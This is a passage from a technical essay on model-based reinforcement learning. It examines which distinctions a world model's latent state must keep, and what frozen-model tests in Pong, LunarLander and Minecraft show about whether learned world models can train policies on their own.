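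They tested different rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule increased the length from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Their model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet policies trained on these did worse than policies trained on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, a trained policy's return in the model correlated closely with its return in the environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real return, whereas a policy that exploited the model's errors would make it overestimate.

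DreamerV3's short rollouts get some of the same protection, at the cost of relying on the critic for all later rewards.

Replanning can also help keep predicted returns close to actual ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again from the new observation. On a task where a two-link arm must swing itself upright, its predicted and actual returns stayed close over three seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are probably why. It compared the returns on only this task and warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

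Some systems instead filter imagined experience, keeping only the parts that resemble the training data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* notes that a strict filter discards useful experience, while a loose one lets in states the model can't predict. Passing the filter also doesn't show that real outcomes improved.

### Prediction error and the cost of a plan

The same problem arises for systems such as LeWorldModel, which plan with a latent instead of training a policy in it. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, analyse planners of this type. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted cost of a plan $u$, meaning the distance from the predicted final latent to the goal latent. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost, the distance from the latent the plan actually leads to. If $\hat u$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ the one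 with the lowest true cost, then

$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le 2\,\max_u |\hat D(u) - D(u)|.$$

Suppose no plan's predicted cost is off by more than 0.3. The chosen plan's true cost is then at most 0.3 above its predicted cost. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so the chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's. The best plan's predicted cost is at most 0.3 above its true cost. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 0.6 above the best plan's.

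The maximum covers every plan the planner considers, including plans that lead far from the training data. The average error on recorded data doesn't limit this maximum, since a model could predict every recording perfectly and be wrong by any amount elsewhere. The direction of the error also affects which plan is chosen. If the model makes a bad plan look good, the planner may choose it. You et al. call such a plan a hole. Overestimating a plan's cost does harm only when it leads the planner to reject a good plan.

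Both costs in the theorem are distances in the latent space, so a small gap between predicted and true cost is evidence that the latent dynamics are accurate, but it doesn't show that the latent keeps the information the task needs. In Push-T, for example, an encoder that ignored the block's angle could assign a true cost of zero to a plan that leaves the block turned the wrong way.

You et al. tested whether prediction error tracks control on Push-T and on a navigation task with two rooms. They trained models with either a single-step or a multi-step prediction loss, using three random seeds for each combination of task and loss, for 12 runs in total. The three single-step models for Push-T had similar losses on held-out data, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%.

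Across all twelve runs, the rank correlation between held-out loss and success was 0.024, which is practically zero. A score that measures how well predicted rollouts match real outcomes on states the planner can reach had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between loss and success, but these results don't support the practice of choosing models by loss.

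Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can also lower the success rate within a single training run. In one run, that checkpoint succeeded 90% of the time, while the one from an epoch earlier succeeded 98%. Some of this gap may be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

You et al. report that selecting models by the planner-based score did not outperform selecting them by success rate either. In their experiments, no measure of prediction quality was a better way to choose a model than running the planner and counting how often it succeeded. They also caution that one weak seed accounts for part of the difference between the two training losses on Push-T, and that confirming the difference would take five seeds.

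## Which distinctions a latent state must keep for a policy to improve

A gain that carries over to the real environment supports Kim's conclusion only if a latent lacking the distinctions the task needs would not have produced it (premise 3). In a very small environment, we can use simple arithmetic to find all those distinctions and the faulty latents that would still pass a control test.

### Four latents for one corridor

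A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. If it moves left in cell 1, it stays there. Reaching cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A lamp on the wall is red or green and changes color now and then, which affects nothing else.

An agent that always moves right reaches cell 5 on its second step and earns a return of 0.9, the most this task allows. For an agent that moves at random, let $V_i$ be the value of cell $i$:

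$$V_4 = 0.5 + 0.45\,V_3,\quad V_3 = 0.45\,(V_2+V_4),\quad V_2 = 0.45\,(V_1+V_3),\quad V_1 = 0.45\,(V_1+V_2)$$

Solving these gives $V_3 \approx 0.47$, the value of moving randomly from the start. Now suppose the agent finds the best policy inside a world model. The table compares four latents the model might use.

| Latent | Prediction for a move right from cell 3 | Imagined return of "always right" | Real return of "always right" |
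|---|---|---|---|
| Position and lamp | Cell 4, lamp probably unchanged | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Position only | Cell 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Position, with wrong dynamics | Cell 5 and the reward | 1 | 0.9 |
| Constant | The reward, with a chance of one in seven | 0.625 | 0.9 |

The model with wrong dynamics predicts that every move right covers two cells. Moving right is still the best choice in every cell. From cell 3, for example, the predicted return is 1 for moving right and at most 0.81 for going left first.

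The constant latent is the same whatever the agent sees, so its model can learn only how often each action earns the reward. Random play takes 14 moves on average to reach cell 5. Half of those moves go right, and only the last one earns the reward. The model therefore predicts the reward with probability $\tfrac17$ for a move right and zero for a move left. The imagined return $V$ of "always right" satisfies $V = \tfrac17 + 0.9\cdot\tfrac67 V$, which gives 0.625. Random moves earn about 0.43 in this model, so "always right" again has the higher return.

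All four latents lead to the same policy and raise real return from 0.47 to 0.9. A higher pass mark would not distinguish them, because 0.9 is the maximum return.

### When two situations can share a latent

We can specify what a latent state must keep by specifying which situations it may merge, or give the same code. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes five types of merging rule, each based on a property that the merged states must share.

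Control sufficiency is the rule based on $Q^*$. Kim's condition for it is approximate. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, give an exact form for an encoder $\phi$ and any two histories:

$$\phi(h_1)=\phi(h_2)\;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(h_1,a)=Q^*(h_2,a)\ \text{ for every action } a$$

In the corridor, the lamp never changes $Q^*$, so the latent may drop it. Moving right is worth 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 1 to 4, so the latent must keep all four cells distinct. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates a guarantee for latents that obey the rule when they are used with Q-learning, a standard way to learn the values of actions from experience. If every state and action keeps recurring and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning on the latent finds a policy that is optimal in the original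 problem.

The constant latent violates this rule but still supports the best policy, because moving right is best in every cell. A policy can choose good actions in this corridor without distinguishing between cells, so the formula is stricter than necessary for this task.

A small change to the rewards shows why the extra strictness is useful. Suppose that every move left also gives a reward of 0.07, including a bump against the wall in cell 1. Moving right is still best in every cell. In the constant latent's model, however, "always left" has a return of $0.07/(1-0.9) = 0.7$, more than the 0.625 for "always right", so training in this model produces an agent that moves away from the goal. The agent's return in the real environment is also 0.7, while random moves now get about 0.67. A control test would therefore show an improvement over random moves, although a return of 0.9 was possible.

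Bisimulation is a stricter rule, which merges states only if their rewards and transitions match. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the formal version, which it calls model-irrelevance. For every action $a$ and every group $c$ of merged states,

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{s'\in c}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in c}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

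States merged into one group must give the same reward and have the same chance of leading into each group. In the corridor, cell 4 must stay separate because moving right from it earns a reward. Cell 3 differs from cells 1 and 2 because it leads to cell 4, and cell 2 differs from cell 1 because it leads to cell 3. States that differ only in lamp color can merge, so a latent state that keeps only position meets the requirement.

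Matching transitions without matching rewards is too weak a requirement, because a constant latent would satisfy it. Ni and colleagues therefore note that next-latent prediction must be combined with another condition, such as predicting reward.

Bisimulation also separates some states that control sufficiency would merge. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an action gives a reward of 0.9 immediately in one state but a reward of 1 one step later in another. If all their other actions are also worth the same, the two states have equal $Q^*$ values, but bisimulation separates them because their immediate rewards differ.

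Ni and colleagues prove that a latent satisfies bisimulation if it can predict the reward and the next observation and can update itself from each new observation. Bisimulation in turn implies control sufficiency. Neither implication holds in reverse. Predicting observations alone is not enough because, as Kim points out, two histories can lead to the same future observations and still differ in reward. LeWorldModel trains without reward, so its loss does not by itself guarantee control sufficiency for a task chosen later.

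Researchers also use a graded version of bisimulation. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains an encoder so that the distance between two latents approximates

$$d(s_1,s_2)=|r_1-r_2|+\gamma\,W(P_1,P_2),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over next states. The paper argues that a latent trained to reconstruct its input cannot ignore irrelevant details, because reconstruction needs them. Under "always right", cells 3 and 4 differ in value by only 0.1, but this distance puts them 1.9 apart because their rewards arrive at different times.

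*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in the usual bisimulation metric. The metric fails to represent some distinct situations, which the paper attributes to an imprecise definition of the reward difference. It also gives reward differences and next-state differences fixed weights, although the importance of each varies between tasks and stages of training.

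### Models that give the right values

Bisimulation concerns which states a latent merges. Value equivalence concerns what a model predicts once someone has chosen a representation of the state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the Bellman update, the step that computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the update is

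$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

averaged over the policy's actions and the next states they lead to. Let $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ be the same update computed with the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal V.$$

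A single function constrains the model only loosely. In the environment, moving left from cell 4 leads to cell 3. Suppose a model sends the agent to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability, and $\mathcal V$ contains only the function that maps each cell to its number. The model's average is 3, the same as in the environment, so the model passes. If $\mathcal V$ also contains the function that squares the cell number, the environment gives 9 and the model gives $(4+16)/2 = 10$, so the model fails.

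Every added policy or function is another equation the model must satisfy, so the set of value-equivalent models can shrink but never grow, and it always contains the true model. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones leaves the set unchanged. The corridor has five cells and two actions, so its transition probabilities contain 40 free numbers. Suppose $\Pi$ contains "always left" and "always right", so that it covers both actions. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, three independent functions then leave at most 20 of these numbers free, and five leave none.

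If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, only a perfect model passes. It must predict even the lamp's color, because one of those functions equals 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this by comparing only the values of policies. A model is proper value equivalent if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

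$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

If none of the policies uses the lamp, none of their values depends on it, and the model can predict any color for it. In general, many different models satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee only requires $\Pi$ to contain all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

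A model that meets this condition can give every policy the correct value even if its latent dynamics do not match the environment. In a grid of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues sampled a model that often moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. The errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the correct value.

The guarantee can fail if the set omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the best one. In practice, training covers far fewer policies than the full deterministic set. Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper bound on the value error for the policy currently acting. When they also trained MuZero's model on the values of stored earlier policies, the median score over 57 Atari games improved slightly. How well MuZero's model evaluates policies unlike its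 own has to be measured.

### Getting the order of actions right

The corridor model with two-cell moves fails even proper value equivalence, because it assigns "always right" a value of 1 when the true value is 0.9. It still passes the control test because it ranks moving right above moving left in every cell.

The policy improvement theorem explains why this is enough. An action's value here is the expected return from taking it and then following the old policy. If the new policy always picks an action worth at least as much as the old policy's value in that state, it does at least as well as the old policy everywhere. In cell 3, going right is worth about 0.64 and going left about 0.30 when random moves follow, while the random policy itself is worth 0.47. A model could predict 5 and 2 instead and still produce the improvement, because it would still rank right above left.

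Exact values would reveal much more about the dynamics. The exact value of moving right from cell 3 is 0.9, so the move must lead to a cell worth 1, and only cell 4 is worth 1. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of inference works for almost every reward function when the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. It can fail in a maze with a single goal. Two cells equally far from the goal have the same value, so an action's value can't show which of them it leads to.

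When outcomes are partly random, a single reward function can leave even more about the transitions undetermined. With four or more states, some environments have transitions that no single reward function can identify, even given the exact value of every policy at every discount factor.

A control test gives far less information than this because it measures only the real return of one or two policies. It cannot detect a wrong value that leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

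### A task that needs the lamp

Now suppose the lamp keeps one color for the whole episode, with red and green equally likely. The goal is still cell 5 when the lamp is green, but it is cell 1 when the lamp is red. "Always right", the policy that all four latents produced, earns 0.9 in green episodes and nothing in red ones, for an average of 0.45. Random moves earn slightly more, 0.47. A latent that keeps position and lamp color lets the agent walk straight to the goal and earn 0.9 in every episode.

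Even this task does not expose every latent that lacks the lamp. Suppose a latent records the agent's position and whether it has visited cell 5. The agent can go right first and turn back if cell 5 gives no reward. In a red episode it reaches cell 1 on its sixth step, for a return of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so its average return is about 0.745. This is a large rise from 0.47, and only a comparison with the 0.9 that another latent allows would reveal the omission.

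The new task doesn't reveal the wrong dynamics either. If the model with two-cell moves also keeps the lamp, the agent still heads towards the right end and earns 0.9. A different reward exposes the error. Suppose arriving in cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while arriving in cell 5 ends it with no reward. The best move from cell 3 is now to the right, for a return of 1. The faulty model predicts that this move overshoots into cell 5, so the agent goes left to cell 2, from where the model predicts a jump to cell 4. The real move from cell 2 takes the agent back to cell 3, so it moves between the two cells forever and earns nothing.

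A control test is therefore only as demanding as its tasks. It reveals missing information and wrong dynamics only when they change the agent's actions in a way that lowers reward.

A benchmark can have many tasks without requiring any one latent state to keep many distinctions. DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks, but it trains a new world model for each one, so no single latent state had to serve all of them. Dreamer 4 is a harder test in this respect because its 20 Minecraft tasks share one world model. But these tasks test different distinctions only to the extent that they require different behavior, and getting a wooden pickaxe probably depends on much the same information as getting a stone one.

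### VPFlow: poor predictions and useful values

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, tested on a larger scale whether planning needs accurate predictions. Their system, VPFlow, learns to reach goals from recorded behavior that contains no rewards. Any later moment in a recording can serve as a goal for an earlier one. If each step before arrival costs 1, a goal $d$ steps away has a return of

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

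With a discount of 0.99, this is about −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and −63 for one 100 steps away. The recording supplies $d$, so the value function can learn from these numbers without bootstrapping.

During training, the model starts from a recorded state and runs forward along the recorded actions. At each step, the value predicted from the imagined latent must match the return from the state the recording reached. The loss does not require the imagined latent to match the encoding of that state, so the model can produce any latent that gives the right value.

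VPFlow's policy turns random noise into a sequence of 16 actions that resemble the recorded behavior. The planner adjusts the noise to find a sequence with high predicted progress towards the goal, executes some of its actions, and plans again.

Hu and Xu compared this system with a version that trains its model to predict the next latent. The change reduced prediction error by one to eight orders of magnitude but did not raise the success rate on any of four datasets. Success fell from 78.4% to 28.0% in a robot task with a cube, buttons, a drawer and a window, and from 79.2% to zero in a task where a robot moves a cube using camera images.

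Encoder collapse can't explain the drop from 78.4% to 28.0% on the cube task, because in that task the system receives the state directly and has no learned encoder. On image tasks, adding the penalty that LeWorldModel uses to keep latents spread out improved results but did not close the gap.

The two versions also train their value functions on different data. VPFlow uses imagined latents, the same kind its value function scores during planning, while the comparison version uses only encoded states. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from what the dynamics predict.

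Hu and Xu also compared imagined latents with encoded ones over 16-step rollouts on successful episodes of an image task. Relative to the latents' size, VPFlow's imagined latents were further from the encoded ones than the comparison version's were, but the gap in value between imagined and encoded latents was typically smaller for VPFlow. Each system's own value function supplied both values, so a small gap shows that the model and value function agree, not that the values are correct.

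VPFlow's planning succeeded 63.2% of the time on average across 17 datasets where the agent receives the state directly, compared with 32.9% for the best model-free method tested. On 13 image datasets, the averages were 37.6% and 27.5%, though VPFlow did worse than the best competing method on image-based mazes and puzzles. Hu and Xu tuned VPFlow's training and planning settings separately for each dataset.

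LeWorldModel, TD-MPC2 and a third latent planner scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets. All three train their latents to predict future latents, but they also search over raw actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latent. VPFlow's average success across all 30 datasets was 10.0% when Hu and Xu made it search over raw actions, 28.0% with no search, and 52.1% with its usual search.

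Longer searches also hurt on some datasets, where the success rate peaked and then fell while the predicted score kept rising. Model exploitation produces this pattern.

VPFlow shows that a planner can succeed with a model that predicts the next latent badly. The planner's success is good evidence that the model's latents carry information about progress towards goals, but weak evidence that its latent dynamics match those of the environment.

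### Discarding detail and new rewards

Supporters of value equivalence reply that a latent is supposed to discard detail, because a model with limited capacity can't represent everything and should keep what planning will use. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that ordinary training, which maximizes the probability of the observed transitions, can miss a model with exactly the right updates even when the system could represent one.

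They also compared the two kinds of training in a four-room grid, a simple game of catch and Cart Pole, using models with restricted capacity. Policies from the value-equivalent models mostly did better, especially when capacity was most restricted. Kim similarly holds that preserving more information does not by itself make a latent better.

This reply is convincing for a fixed task. In the first corridor, the agent would gain nothing from a latent that included the lamp. The omission becomes a problem if the reward changes so that the lamp matters. Training only on the first corridor does not reward the system for encoding the lamp, and if the latent is the same for red and green, no new policy or value function based on it can treat the two colors differently. Fixing this requires retraining the encoder. Wrong dynamics are easier to repair, because the latent still contains the position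 and only the dynamics need more training.

Training on several rewards reduces the problem because each reward can make new distinctions matter. Letcher and colleagues took agents that learn action values for several goals and searched for the transition model most consistent with each agent's values. In a four-room grid with deterministic movement, one goal was enough to recover the transitions almost perfectly. Four goals were enough when a wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 were enough when the agent was randomly teleported.

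They also trained agents to move a simulated two-link arm to four fingertip positions. The agents' value estimates were inaccurate, but the transition model recovered from them was very accurate. Policies trained only inside that model were close to optimal on three new goals. One of these goals was to reach a particular joint velocity, although the training rewards depended only on position. In this case, training on a few rewards captured enough about the dynamics to train policies for quite different rewards.

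This result does not show that a learned latent would transfer equally well, because the agents received the arm's angles and velocities directly, not through an encoder that could have discarded them. Velocity also affects where the fingertip goes next, so tracking it can help an agent even when the reward depends only on position. The lamp in the first corridor affects nothing, so tracking it does not help an agent learn to reach cell 5.

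VPFlow has a similar advantage over a system trained on one reward. Its goals come from across the recorded data, so its latents have to support many tasks from the start. Theorems about agents that can handle many goals extend this reasoning to causal structure.

When future rewards are unknown, keeping more than the current task needs can help because a later reward may depend on it. DreamerV3 shapes its latent mainly by reconstructing images, so in the first corridor its training would encourage the latent to keep the lamp's color before any reward depended on it. But some of the latent's capacity then goes to details that may never matter.

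## Testing the model apart from the agent that was trained with it

The result of a control test depends on the policy as well as the task. Researchers usually report the return in the real environment of an agent whose policy and world model were trained together, and this return can be high even when the model is poor.

During joint training, new real data keep correcting the model. Suppose again that a Cart Pole model wrongly predicts that three quick pushes to the left freeze the pole upright. In Dyna-style training, the policy learns this trick in imagination and then tries it on the real cart, where the pole falls over. The failure enters the replay buffer, the next round of training corrects the model, and the trick stops working in imagination too. After many such rounds the policy balances the pole well, but in large part because trials on the real cart exposed each error soon after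 the policy began to exploit it.

The model also has to be accurate only near the states that the current policy visits. A skilled controller keeps the pole within a few degrees of vertical, so its imagined rollouts rarely include a pole that leans further. The model could be badly wrong about a pole at 30 degrees without lowering the agent's score. A policy trained from scratch would run into the error at once, because early on it often lets the pole lean that far.

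*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a world model trained this way may act mainly as a "local data augmentor", generating variations on the current policy's recent experience. These variations can help the policy learn even if the model would be a poor simulator on its own.

### The frozen-model test

A frozen-model test takes away the new data and the familiar policy. It has four steps:

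1. Train an agent in the usual way and measure its real return.
2. Fix the weights of its world model and discard its policy and value function.
3. Train a new policy from random weights on imagined rollouts from the fixed model, with no further learning signal from the real environment.
4. Measure the new policy's real return, and compare it with the original agent's return and with random play.

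A policy that finds an error in the model can keep exploiting it, because the model no longer changes. The policy also starts from scratch, so the model has to be accurate for unskilled play, skilled play and whatever the policy tries in between. Step 3 should keep the original agent's learning algorithm, since a different one could change the score for reasons unrelated to the model. The comparison with random play shows whether the new policy learned anything from the model.

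### Five agents in Atari Pong

Lu and colleagues ran this test on five agents that learn Pong from 100,000 steps of real play. DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM predict latents. Simulus predicts a sequence of discrete codes that stand for parts of the image, and DIAMOND generates the next image directly. Lu and colleagues first reproduced each agent and checked that its score was comparable to the published one. They then froze each agent's final world model and trained a new policy inside it with that agent's own learning procedure. The table gives the mean real return over 20 games and the standard deviation between games.

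| Agent | Policy trained with the model | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 ± 3.3 | −20.9 ± 0.3 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 ± 2.4 | −9.6 ± 12.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 ± 1.3 | −13.3 ± 7.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 ± 0.6 | −11.6 ± 8.3 |
| STORM | 18.7 ± 1.6 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |

The lowest possible return is −21, and random play averages −20.7. The new policies trained in the frozen models of DreamerV3 and STORM scored no better than random play. Those trained in the other three models scored 7 to 11 points above it, which is enough to support Kim's modest claim that a model has captured some behaviorally relevant structure. But all five new policies lost on average, while four of the original agents beat the opponent easily.

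Part of DreamerV3's drop may have another cause, since a frozen-model test removes the real rewards that its critic normally learns from.

Lu and colleagues looked for errors in the models by having a separate controller, trained in real Pong, play inside each one. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and the agent's own paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's model the ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways, in Simulus's the ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's model failed to respond properly to the controller's actions. The agents' original policies had produced visually consistent rollouts in the same models. We would expect this difference if each model is accurate mainly for behavior close to that of the policy that trained with it.

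These failures are much stronger evidence against the models' predictions than against their encoders. STORM's original policy chose its actions from latents and scored 18.7 in the real game, so the latents that STORM computes from real images must keep nearly everything needed to win at Pong. The failure came from training on latents that the model imagines. The original agent's score can therefore be good evidence about an encoder even when it is poor evidence about the latent dynamics trained with it.

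Lu and colleagues extended the test to the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, leaving out DIAMOND because each game would have taken about 17 days on one graphics card. The new policies scored lower than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. Across all 104 comparisons, the new policies scored lower in 93, tied in four and scored higher in seven.

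The size of the gap varies greatly between games. In Crazy Climber, TWISTER's new policy scored 81,410 against the original's 87,665, which is well within the variation between episodes. In Up N Down, it scored 722 against 43,675. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800. The fault that Lu and colleagues saw in STORM's Pong model may explain these zeros, because a policy can't learn which actions are good from a model in which actions make little difference. A problem with the learning algorithm could also produce them.

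Each result comes from a single training seed, so another run could change the outcome in any one game. Chance is unlikely to explain 93 drops out of 104, but the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

### Freezing the model while the policy keeps learning

Lu and colleagues also tested their explanation for the gap. They stopped updating the world model at different points in training but let the existing policy keep learning and collecting data. If the agents depend on continual correction, freezing the model should lower their returns, and freezing it earlier should lower them more. Every run lasted one and a half times the normal training length. The table gives the final returns in Pong, starting with the agent whose return fell most when its model was frozen at the end of normal training.

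| Agent | Never frozen | Frozen halfway through normal training | Frozen at three quarters | Frozen at the end of normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| DIAMOND | 20.8 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

DreamerV3 fits the first prediction well. Even after its model had completed normal training, training the policy further in the frozen model reduced its score to the minimum. DIAMOND and TWISTER also lost points, but they lost fewer when their models were frozen earlier, contrary to the second prediction. Simulus scored higher with a frozen model than with one that kept updating. Lu and colleagues conclude that continual updating explains part of the gap but not all of it.

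In STORM's frozen-model test, an existing policy finished at 20.0 with the model frozen at the end of normal training, but a policy trained from scratch in such a model scored −21.0. A model that is accurate near skilled play and inaccurate elsewhere would produce both results. However, the existing policy would also have kept its score if it had stopped changing.

### A fixed model that taught a policy to land

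An agent can learn a good policy from a fixed world model. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) studies LunarLander, a simulated task in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The agent observes eight numbers that describe the lander's physical state, so the task doesn't test whether an encoder can extract information from images.

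Smolyanskiy and Shock trained a Dreamer-style world model on 872 episodes, about 181,000 steps, flown by two people with a deliberate mix of clean landings, near misses and crashes. They then fixed the model and trained a policy from scratch inside it, using imagined 15-step rollouts that started from recorded situations. On 100 new episodes, the policy had a mean return of +189.5. A model-free agent scored +183.7 after training on 11.8 million real steps, about 65 times as many as were recorded. This difference is well within the noise. The policy trained in imagination landed with a return above 200 more often, in 70 episodes against 49, but it also failed badly more often, with five returns below −100 against one.

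The figure of 65 excludes the real episodes used to choose which model and policy to report. Smolyanskiy and Shock saved 100 checkpoints of the world model during training and tested each by running a planner with it for 20 real episodes. If these 2,000 episodes lasted as long as those at two of the better checkpoints, they would total about 760,000 steps, four times the size of the original recording. They then trained a policy in each of nine checkpoints, saved each policy 20 times, and scored all 180 saved policies on 100 episodes each. The figure also excludes the search for the model-free agent's best checkpoint.

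This search inflated the scores, because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. The chosen policy scored +217.5 on the episodes used for selection and +189.5 on new ones, a drop of 28 points. The model-free agent's score dropped by only 9 points. The score on new episodes is free of this bias, so it is sound evidence that one fixed model could train a good policy, but it doesn't show that anyone could have identified that model from the recording alone.

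Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained a policy without a world model, by having it copy the human pilots' actions in the 285 best episodes. It averaged +185.6 over 20 episodes when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities. The recording therefore contained enough skilled flying to train a good policy without imagined rollouts. But the policy trained in imagination was never trained to copy those actions, so it must have learned to land from the model's predictions.

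### Why measurements of the model could not replace a test flight

The planner in this study searches over sampled action sequences, as TD-MPC2 does, and looks 25 steps ahead. In the main training run, the planner's smoothed real return peaked at +153 around epoch 310 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and collapsed after epoch 380, although the world model's loss on held-out data kept improving throughout. All nine checkpoints used for policy training came from before the collapse, so it is unclear whether later checkpoints would also have trained good policies.

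Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign that would not require flying the lander. They took 27 measurements, including held-out loss, errors in multi-step predictions and the model's sensitivity to actions. For each, they computed the average over training, the final value, the largest drop and the overall trend, which gave 108 candidate predictors. They compared these predictors with the planner's success across 17 training runs.

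With 108 candidates, some will correlate with the outcome by luck. A permutation test allows for this by shuffling the outcomes between runs many times and recording the strongest correlation any candidate reaches each time. No candidate passed. The best had an absolute correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but on 12 new runs its correlation was between −0.17 and −0.09. Seventeen runs are too few to rule out a weaker predictor, but You and colleagues similarly found that held-out loss was unrelated to success on Push-T.

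The model's predictions of crashes suggest why such measurements can miss the problem. A crash loses the agent 100 points. When the model observed a crash, it predicted a reward of about −80, but when it had to imagine the same crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted only −7 to −10. The error was similar in healthy and collapsing runs, so it could not be used to tell them apart. Collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions, while the measurements start from recorded states and cover only a short period after them.

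An earlier version of the paper claimed that one of the authors' own measurements could predict the collapse, based on a single run with a correlation of −0.71. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and the authors withdrew the claim. They also found that the same seed and settings led to a collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. These differences between runs are a reason for caution about any study with one training run per model, including the Atari results.

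### What Dreamer 4's fixed model contributed

Dreamer 4 is a harder case than LunarLander because its model has to predict Minecraft from images. DreamerV3 also found diamonds in Minecraft, but Hafner and colleagues report that its agents interacted with the game for 100 million steps, so new data could keep correcting the model. Dreamer 4 had no such correction because all its real data came from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of human play.

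Hafner and colleagues report success rates before and after imagination training, which show how much it helped. The agent almost always collected logs both before (99.6%) and after (99.1%). Success at making an iron ingot rose from 27.8% to 39.5%, and at making an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. Diamonds went from none to seven in 1,000 episodes. The average time to a successful iron pickaxe fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

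This experiment is only a partial frozen-model test, because the policy began as an imitation of human players and a penalty during training kept it close to that imitation. The model was therefore never used to improve an unskilled policy, and it had to be accurate mainly around the kind of play in its recordings. However, new data could not correct the model during the experiment, so the result is better evidence about the model than DreamerV3's success in collecting diamonds in Minecraft.

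The experiment also separates the value of the model's internal representation from the value of practising in the model. A policy trained from scratch to imitate the players made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes. One that started from Gemma 3, a general model trained on images and text, did so in 11.2%, and one that started from Dreamer 4's world model did so in 16.9%. Imagination training then added another 12 points, bringing the rate to 29.0%, so Fujimoto and colleagues' hypothesis that world models help through their representations doesn't fully explain the result. The gain from 0.6% to 16.9% isn't purely due to the representation either, because the world model had learned from all the recordings, while the policy trained from scratch had used only some of them.

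Hafner and colleagues also tested the model with a human player, who had no part in its training. The player used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside the learned model, including digging a pit, riding a boat and building a wall three blocks square. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best earlier Minecraft model, which often generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. The tasks were short, so they are weak evidence about a 20-minute search for diamonds, but they show that the model responds sensibly to actions chosen by a player other than the agent trained with it.

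### Changing one part and keeping the rest

A frozen-model score depends on the model's design, its training data and the algorithm that trains the new policy. A matched comparison changes one of these and holds the others fixed, so researchers can attribute a difference in the score to that change.

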